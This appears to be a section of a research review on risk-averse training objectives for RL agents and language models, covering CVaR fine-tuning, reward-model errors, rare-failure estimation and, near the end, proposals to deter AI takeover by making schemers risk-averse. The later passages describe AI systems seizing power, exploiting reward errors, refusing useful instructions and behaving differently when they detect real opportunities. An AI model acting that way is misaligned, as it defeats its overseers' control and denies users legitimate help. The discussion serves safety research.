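*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to the possible replies to each prompt, then averages the results over prompts. The paper describes Chaudhary and colleagues' method as having the same objective, although that method ranks replies to different prompts against one another.

Their model takes $\alpha$ as an input, so an operator can change the level of caution after training. A second network predicts the $\alpha$-quantile of the score for each prompt, and this quantile is the target in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. A small third network turns $\alpha$ into weights on five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. The adjustments and the third network together add about 1% more parameters.

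The main tests used Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels between. On a safety dataset at $\alpha = 0.2$, the adjustable model had a CVaR of 8.54, almost the same as the 8.58 for a model trained only at that level. Prompting an untrained model to be cautious gave only 0.98. A separate language model rated the single-level models' replies safer in 52% to 56% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues also report that the method works comparably well on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

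It is less clear that an operator needs the adjustment. On the safety dataset, a model trained for $\alpha = 0.1$ scored 9.14 when tested at $\alpha = 0.8$, against 9.21 for a model trained for 0.8. Training for more caution barely lowered the score, as one would expect when the model controls the randomness. The gap was larger on movie reviews, at 0.79 against 0.91, but the results varied too much between runs to be sure. Liu and colleagues leave open how to choose $\alpha$, and they warn that a user could also make the model less cautious.

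### Nested risk at every token

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, add a risk measure to DPO, which trains a model directly on ranked pairs of replies. The risk they control is drift from the reference model, which is different from the risk of a harmful reply. At each token, they apply CVaR or entropic risk to

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid \text{text so far})}{\pi_\theta(z \mid \text{text so far})}$$

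over the possible next tokens $z$, and add the results along the reply. The usual KL divergence would take the plain average of this quantity.

In tests on GPT-2 Large, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, the method usually reduced drift and predicted people's preferences at least as well as an existing token-level version of DPO. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with those of a fixed opponent, it won 55.7% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 44.7% for DPO and 53.0% for the better of two token-level versions. The paper identifies the opponent as both GPT-4 and a much weaker 12-billion-parameter model, so these figures are useful only for comparing the methods with one another.

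Nested measures are also an awkward fit for human feedback. People usually compare whole replies, so their choices provide no basis for preferring one policy over another with the same distribution of total reward. *RA-PbRL* (2024) gives an example in which nested CVaR still assigns two such policies different values.

The largest model in any of these fine-tuning experiments has 8 billion parameters. The experiments don't show whether a leading laboratory trains its released models on a tail objective. A low rate of harmful replies from those models wouldn't show this either, just as crash records don't for robotaxis.

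### Reward models that predict a distribution

A reward model that gives each reply a single score can't distinguish a reply that everyone finds acceptable from one that some people love and others hate. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) therefore trains a reward model to predict a distribution of scores. Its data combined helpfulness labels with harmlessness labels, so the same reply could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

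*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. Its jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scores the harmful answer higher.

| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
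| Single score, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, judged with risk aversion | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Risk aversion more than halved the distributional model's jailbreak rate without lowering its accuracy on helpfulness. A reward model trained only on harmlessness did better on jailbreaks but no better than chance at picking the more helpful reply. These tests don't show how often a language model trained on the risk-averse scores would give harmful answers.

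In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained a policy using a distributional reward model. The reward model uses Llama-3 8B, learns quantiles of people's ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. It scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for a standard model of the same size. Most of that gain seems to come from learning a separate rating for each quality, because an earlier model that did so without predicting distributions scored 90.8.

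Dorka trained the policy on the average exponential utility over the predicted distribution instead of the single score, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of risk aversion. Suppose that 90% of people rate a reply 8 and the rest rate it 0. Its mean rating is 7.2, but at $\lambda = 1$ it has the same utility as a reply that everyone rates 2.3. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it has the same utility as a reply that everyone rates 6.8. Dorka reports that the resulting policy gave fewer extremely negative responses than one trained on the single score.

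The combined distribution may overstate disagreement because Dorka adds the quantiles of the separate ratings at each level. This is correct only if the people who find a reply least helpful also find it most harmful. The method also captures only disagreement between people, not uncertainty in the reward model itself.

### When the reward model is wrong

A tail average of learned scores gives extra weight to the reward model's mistakes. Suppose a batch of 1,000 replies contains 10 harmful ones, and the reward model gives very low scores to those 10 and, by mistake, to 40 harmless replies that mention medicines. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the algorithm trains only on these 50, so 80% of them are mistakes, compared with 4% of the full batch. The language model may learn mainly to avoid mentioning medicines. If the reward model gives a harmful reply a high score, the reply never enters the tail. Ignoring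 the reply is better than reinforcing it, as ordinary training would, but the language model still doesn't learn to avoid it.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analysed what happens when an adversary reverses some of the human labels. Their agent gets one comparison after each of $K$ runs, and the adversary can reverse up to $C$ of them. The algorithm gives less weight to a comparison if it knows little about the features involved, which limits the damage that any one false label can do. If it knows the transition probabilities, its regret for static CVaR grows at most as

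$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. Here $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly people's choices respond to differences in reward.

Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the first term of the upper bound by about 4.5 and the second, which comes from the false labels, by 20. Over 100,000 runs, the second term exceeds the first with more than about 316 false labels at $\alpha = 1$, but with more than only about 71 at $\alpha = 0.05$. Because this is an upper bound, false labels may do less damage in practice. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the weighted algorithm had lower regret than an unweighted version. The theory assumes that rewards are linear in known features, which isn't true of a language model's rewards.

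A KL penalty can fail to stop a policy from exploiting large overestimates in the learned reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as true usefulness plus an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high learned reward while barely diverging from the reference model and being no more useful than it.

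Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. The reference model then makes an error above 1,000 in one of every billion replies. A policy that raises this chance to 1% increases its average score by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If the policy instead produces errors above one million in one of every 100,000 replies, the average score also rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. With light-tailed errors, such as Gaussian ones, a small divergence allows only a small gain.

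CVaR would remove the incentive for this exploit because it excludes the best $1-\alpha$ fraction of replies. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a huge score on 1% of replies adds nothing. A policy could still exploit a moderate error on every reply, though that would usually require more drift. If the scores were heavy-tailed at the low end instead, a few extremely low scores could dominate the CVaR.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They were mainly looking for extremely high scores, so the result doesn't establish how errors behave among the lowest scores. They also warn that errors probably depend on a reply's true usefulness and, if so, light tails alone don't guarantee a good outcome.

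### Objectives that favour the upper tail

For problems with checkable answers, some researchers want the opposite of CVaR. If a program can test a thousand attempts and keep the best, one excellent attempt is worth more than a thousand mediocre ones. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, introduced TailRL for this case. With rewards between 0 and 1, it maximises

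$$\int_0^1 \log \mathbb{P}(r > \tau)\,d\tau.$$

Without the logarithm, this objective would be the mean reward. The logarithm multiplies the gradient at each threshold $\tau$ by $1/\mathbb{P}(r > \tau)$, so a threshold that only one attempt in a hundred exceeds counts a hundred times as much as in ordinary training. The gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the expected best reward among $k$ attempts, with weight $1/k$ for each $k$.

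TailRL learned a maze task from starting policies that succeeded only 0.01% of the time, where standard methods failed. On a task of making programs faster, TailRL's best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original program, while the standard methods ended up copying it.

The same objective would make an agent reckless in the shortcut example. If we rescale returns so that −1000 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, the safe route always earns 0.998. Its TailRL value is minus infinity because it never exceeds a higher threshold, while the shortcut's value is −0.001. The agent would prefer the shortcut however likely the disaster was, as long as some trips succeeded. In practice, the objective depends on the number of attempts in each training group. With eight attempts, the agent would accept a disaster probability of up to about 0.54%, compared with 0.2% for an agent that maximises the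 mean.

TailRL still penalises bad outcomes. Nearly all attempts exceed the lowest thresholds, so those thresholds have about the same weight as in ordinary training, but rare high rewards count for more. This extra weight does little harm if a checker discards failures before anyone uses them, such as programs that fail their tests. It is poorly suited to replies that go straight to a user or actions that nobody can undo. Ramasubramanian and colleagues used tasks in locating objects in images, navigating mazes, finding items on a screen and speeding up code. None of these tasks measures whether a model trained with TailRL becomes less cautious in conversation.

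TailRL also magnifies errors in the checker. If one attempt in a thousand gets full marks by cheating the test, and no honest attempt scores as high, only cheating attempts earn reward at the top thresholds. With eight attempts per group, those thresholds get about eight times the weight they have in ordinary training.

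## Whether risk aversion prevents rare catastrophes

An agent that maximises 5% CVaR avoids the shortcut if it knows the odds. Whether training an agent this way would prevent a real catastrophe depends on five premises:

1. The reward scores the catastrophe as very bad.
2. The agent's model or training environment gives it a positive probability.
3. It appears often enough in training for the agent to learn from it.
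4. The objective gives it enough weight to change the agent's choice.
5. The trained policy meets the same conditions in use as in training.

When all five hold, the protection can be large. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, trained an agent to drive a simulated truck through an intersection where obstacles hid the crossing traffic. An agent that maximised mean return drove through at full speed and collided in 10.8% of test runs. One that maximised CVaR at a level of 0.5 slowed down near the blind spot and collided in 0.1%. But these collisions were common, so the agent had many examples to learn from, and the test traffic resembled the training traffic.

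### Rewards that favour a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. For nine of the functions, they could compare a drive that crashes halfway to the destination with leaving the car parked, and seven of the nine scored the crash higher.

Risk aversion can't correct a reward function that scores a crash above staying parked. A successful drive scores higher still, so every outcome of driving beats staying parked. A car that optimizes any monotone risk measure, even the worst case, will therefore drive.

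Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before each of the nine reward functions would favour leaving it parked. Even the strictest favoured driving when the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Applying 5% CVaR would lower that threshold roughly twentyfold, to about 100 times the teenager's rate.

Designers can raise the penalty for crashing. In practice, all eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. This can correct frequent mistakes, but a crash that happens once in 100,000 drives will seldom occur during the trials. Before training begins, a designer can instead calculate the crash rate that would be acceptable under a reward function.

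### Catastrophes missing from training

CVaR and entropic risk give more weight to bad outcomes, but they can't add weight to an outcome that has zero probability in the training data. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) describes a driving agent that had trained only among vehicles moving at 15 to 35 metres per second. When the researchers put a stationary vehicle in its path, it braked too late and hit it. The agent was not risk-averse, but a CVaR objective could not have given weight to such a crash, because none occurred in training.

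Risk aversion learned from familiar hazards may also protect against new ones that call for the same response. For example, a car that keeps a long following distance because other cars sometimes brake hard also has more time to react to a stationary car. Risk aversion is less likely to help when the new hazard calls for a conflicting response, since a car that brakes hard whenever it is unsure may be hit from behind.

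Another approach is to make the agent avoid actions whose outcomes it knows little about. *RACER* (2024), a method for learning to drive fast, applies its risk measure to an ensemble of critics, on the view that ignorance contributes more than chance to catastrophic failures during training. But every network in an ensemble can fail to predict the same disaster, as the 400 trips without a failure showed.

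### Searching for rare failures

Even if the training environment includes a disaster, it may occur too rarely for the agent to estimate its risk accurately. In 67% of batches of 400 runs, a 1-in-1,000 disaster doesn't occur, so the agent gets no warning. In the other batches, the agent overestimates the risk. Even one disaster among the 20 runs in the worst 5% lowers the shortcut's estimated CVaR from 10 to −40.5, well below the true −10.2.

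More ordinary data may not be enough. Pérez Mendoza and Godin found no systematic improvement in either policy as they added training paths in their hedging experiment.

A designer can instead search for failures deliberately. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* for a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid robot, which failed if it fell. The typical humanoid agent trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and then failed about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester running random episodes would need more of them than the agent used in training to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

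The researchers trained a network to predict the probability of failure, $f(x)$, from the starting condition $x$, such as the shape of the track or the robot's pose. The finished agent failed too rarely to supply enough examples, so the network learned from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. To find a failure, the method draws many starting conditions, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

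The same predictions can speed up estimates of the overall failure rate. The method samples starting conditions from a distribution $Q$ that favours risky ones, then corrects for this with weights:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

where $P$ is the original distribution and $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The best choice of $Q$ is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. Errors in $f$ make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, provided that $f$ is never zero where a failure is possible.

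The table gives the number of episodes each approach needed. The search figures are medians over five agents, and the estimation figures are the episodes needed to estimate the true rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability.

| Task | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
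| Estimate the failure rate, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

Uesato and colleagues also tried to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Guided sampling selected an agent that was more than three times as reliable.

A designer could add the failures found this way to the training data to give a risk-averse agent examples to learn from. But the method works only if earlier versions of the agent fail in similar ways to the final one. It also searches only the starting conditions the designer has specified, so it can't find a hazard that the simulator leaves out.

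Researchers have since developed related methods for language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) changes a model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, then reweights the samples. This method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues instead train a modified copy of the model to produce the rare event. They tested their method on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in 1 billion. For one group of events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the copy.

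Yang and colleagues tested models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, using events whose probabilities they could check independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. Estimating how often a large agent would delete a database is harder, because the failure may depend on a long series of actions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence from larger systems. It found rare but severe behaviour in all ten open-weight models and both leading models it tested, though it tested the leading models only for excessively long output. These methods measure rare failures but don't by themselves make a model avoid them.

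### How much weight is enough?

Now suppose the agent knows the shortcut's disaster probability, $p$, exactly. The shortcut's mean return is $10 - 1010p$, which is below the safe route's 8 if $p$ is above 1 in 505. Its CVaR is $10 - 1010p/\alpha$ when $p$ is at most $\alpha$, so at the 5% level the agent rejects the shortcut if $p$ is above 1 in 10,100. This threshold is lower than the one for the mean by a factor of $1/\alpha$, or 20, which is the most by which CVaR can multiply a probability.

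An agent that maximises 5% CVaR therefore avoids the shortcut when the probability of disaster is between 1 in 10,100 and 1 in 505, while an ordinary agent takes it. If the disaster is rarer than 1 in 10,100, both agents take the shortcut. A designer could get the same threshold from an ordinary agent by scoring the disaster at −20,190 instead of −1,000.

A probability just below the threshold is still dangerous if many agents take the risk. A thousand vehicles that make ten trips each take the shortcut 10,000 times, and the probability of at least one disaster is

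$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}100}\Big)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

The table compares this with other objectives, each applied to a single trip.

| Objective | Rejects the shortcut if $p$ is above | Chance of disaster in 10,000 trips just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 in 505 | almost 100% |
| Entropic risk, $\beta = 0.001$ | 1 in 872 | almost 100% |
| 5% CVaR | 1 in 10,100 | 63% |
| 0.1% CVaR | 1 in 505,000 | 2% |
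| Entropic risk, $\beta = 0.01$ | 1 in 1.2 million | 0.8% |
| Limit on failure probability | 1 in 1 million, if the designer sets it there | 1% |
| Worst case | 0 | 0% |

Lowering $\alpha$ helps, but the agent then needs more data and must distinguish a probability of 1 in 505,000 from a smaller one. Applying CVaR to the fleet's total return doesn't help, because the returns of independent trips partly average out.

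Entropic risk has no cap, but as the clipping example showed, it is very sensitive to the disaster's score. At $\beta = 0.01$, changing the score from −1000 to −500 raises the threshold probability from 1 in 1.2 million to about 1 in 8,000. The same change only doubles the threshold under CVaR. At $\beta = 0.1$, with the original score, the agent would refuse the shortcut even if the probability of disaster were 1 in $10^{44}$.

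A worst-case agent rejects the shortcut if it has any chance of failing, but it can't distinguish between two risky options with the same worst return. If the safe route also had a one-in-a-billion chance of returning −1000, the agent would be indifferent between it and a shortcut that failed one time in ten.

A direct limit on the probability of failure best fits the aim of preventing rare catastrophes, because the designer can derive it from the expected number of uses. Keeping the chance of any failure below 1% over 10,000 trips requires a limit of about one in a million per trip. However, showing with 95% confidence that a policy meets this limit takes about three million random trips without a failure. The limit also gives the agent no incentive to be safer than required, and the designer needs another rule for situations where no available action meets the limit.

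Repeated use is a much larger problem for language models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once many people use a model. A failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per task has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a billion tasks.

### Conditions that change after training

A policy that stays within its risk limit in training can exceed it in use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that attacks and accidental changes in conditions can make catastrophic failures much more common.

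Few experiments test how risk-averse agents cope with hazards they never met in training. Hoel and colleagues ran a related test with an agent that drove a truck through an intersection. They raised the top speed of crossing traffic from 15 metres per second, the training maximum, to 25, and collisions increased considerably. They then had the truck stop before the intersection, if it still could, whenever the ten networks in the agent's ensemble disagreed too much. This reduced collisions to almost zero, though more runs ended with the truck still waiting. Because the agent maximised its mean return, the result supports detecting unfamiliar conditions more than it supports optimising CVaR.

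*DiffCVaR* (2026) tested CVaR more directly, in robot navigation with more or larger obstacles than in training. The table shows each method's collision rate.

| Method | More obstacles | Larger obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 57.6% | 50.4% |
| CVaR safety constraint alone | 59.6% | 52.8% |
| Learned policy that adapts the CVaR constraint | 7.8% | 3.2% |

The CVaR constraint alone did slightly worse than ordinary learning, while the adaptive method did far better, so the benefit came from combining the constraint with learning. The test doesn't show how the robot would respond to an entirely new kind of hazard, because extra obstacles are a harder version of a familiar one.

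### Paralysis and harm from inaction

Cautious policies are often slower. The adaptive robot took an average of 16 seconds to cross the area with extra obstacles, compared with 6 for the ordinary one. In the test with hidden traffic, the risk-averse truck took about 50% longer to cross the intersection. In denser traffic, lowering the CVaR level from 1 to 0.1 cut collisions from 1.7% to 0.2% but increased the average crossing time from 33 to 45 seconds.

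An agent may also stop acting altogether. Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a large crash penalty could teach a car never to move, because it can't drive safely early in training. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or gradually raising the penalty to its full value as the agent improves. Both suggestions address paralysis during learning, but they don't help if the trained agent still avoids every useful action as too risky.

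Inaction can also cause a disaster. Hoel and colleagues didn't make their fallback rule stop the truck in every case, because the truck could then have stopped in the middle of the intersection and caused more collisions. More generally, if a designer penalises the harm from acting but not the harm from waiting, even a risk-neutral agent has a reason to wait too often.

### AI systems averse to large gambles

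Some researchers want to use risk aversion to prevent a different kind of catastrophe, in which a misaligned AI system (one with goals its developers didn't intend) tries to seize power. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposed paying such systems to cooperate. But a system that always wants more resources may reject any modest offer, since a successful takeover would bring it far more.

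Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, therefore propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about their own resources. They recommend exponential utility with, for example, $\beta = 0.01$ per dollar. Suppose that a takeover attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and brings almost unlimited resources, while failure brings nothing. The developer offers a payment $x$, and the system believes with probability $q$ that it will receive it. The system prefers to cooperate if

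$$q\,(1 - e^{-\beta x}) > p.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.51$, an offer of about \$394 is enough. A risk-neutral system would demand nearly all the resources a takeover could bring.

Unlike the uses of risk aversion in earlier sections, this one doesn't require the system to treat a takeover as a catastrophe. The system declines to attempt a takeover because the attempt would put its own resources at risk. Exponential utility also suits this purpose because the system doesn't become more likely to accept a gamble as it gains resources or as it repeats the same gamble independently.

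The left side of the inequality can never exceed $q$, so no payment can deter a system that thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than the developer is to pay. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit. They argue that less powerful systems will probably come first, and that developers could pay them to reveal their goals or help with safety research. Otherwise, risk aversion might only delay an attempt until it is almost certain to succeed.

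Too much risk aversion causes other problems. A system with a much higher $\beta$ would rather steal \$10 with 99% probability than cooperate for a 51% chance of \$394. A risk-averse system might also refuse useful instructions that slightly increase the chance of something it regards as catastrophic. In an extreme case, a system that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out an even worse future.

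Thornley and MacAskill reply that payment reduces the incentive to refuse, because the system can use the money to make a catastrophe less bad. If the system is 90% sure it could do so, it will follow instructions that raise the risk up to about tenfold. It would need to be 99.9% sure to accept a thousandfold increase. They therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the unrestricted goal of maximising welfare, and recommend it only as one defence among several.

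The proposal depends most on the premise that behaviour learned in training will carry over to deployment, since nobody can safely train a system on real opportunities to take over. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to make risk-averse choices about small sums, then asked it about astronomically large ones. The best methods raised the share of cooperative choices from 2% to about 70%. However, if each choice were independent, a model that cooperates 70% of the time would do so ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the method isn't yet a reliable failsafe.

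In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained models to behave as if that description were always in their instructions. They then tested the models in different formats, such as an open-ended allocation of money instead of a choice from a menu. On these tests, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on the original questions. On two Gemma models, the older training methods did as well or better.

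The training also made all four models favor immediate rewards more, and it made the larger Gemma model too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. Dhoot and colleagues used models with 9 to 31 billion parameters and mostly asked them about imaginary resources. A model may answer such questions cautiously but take risks when it has a real opportunity to gain power, especially if it can tell the two situations apart.
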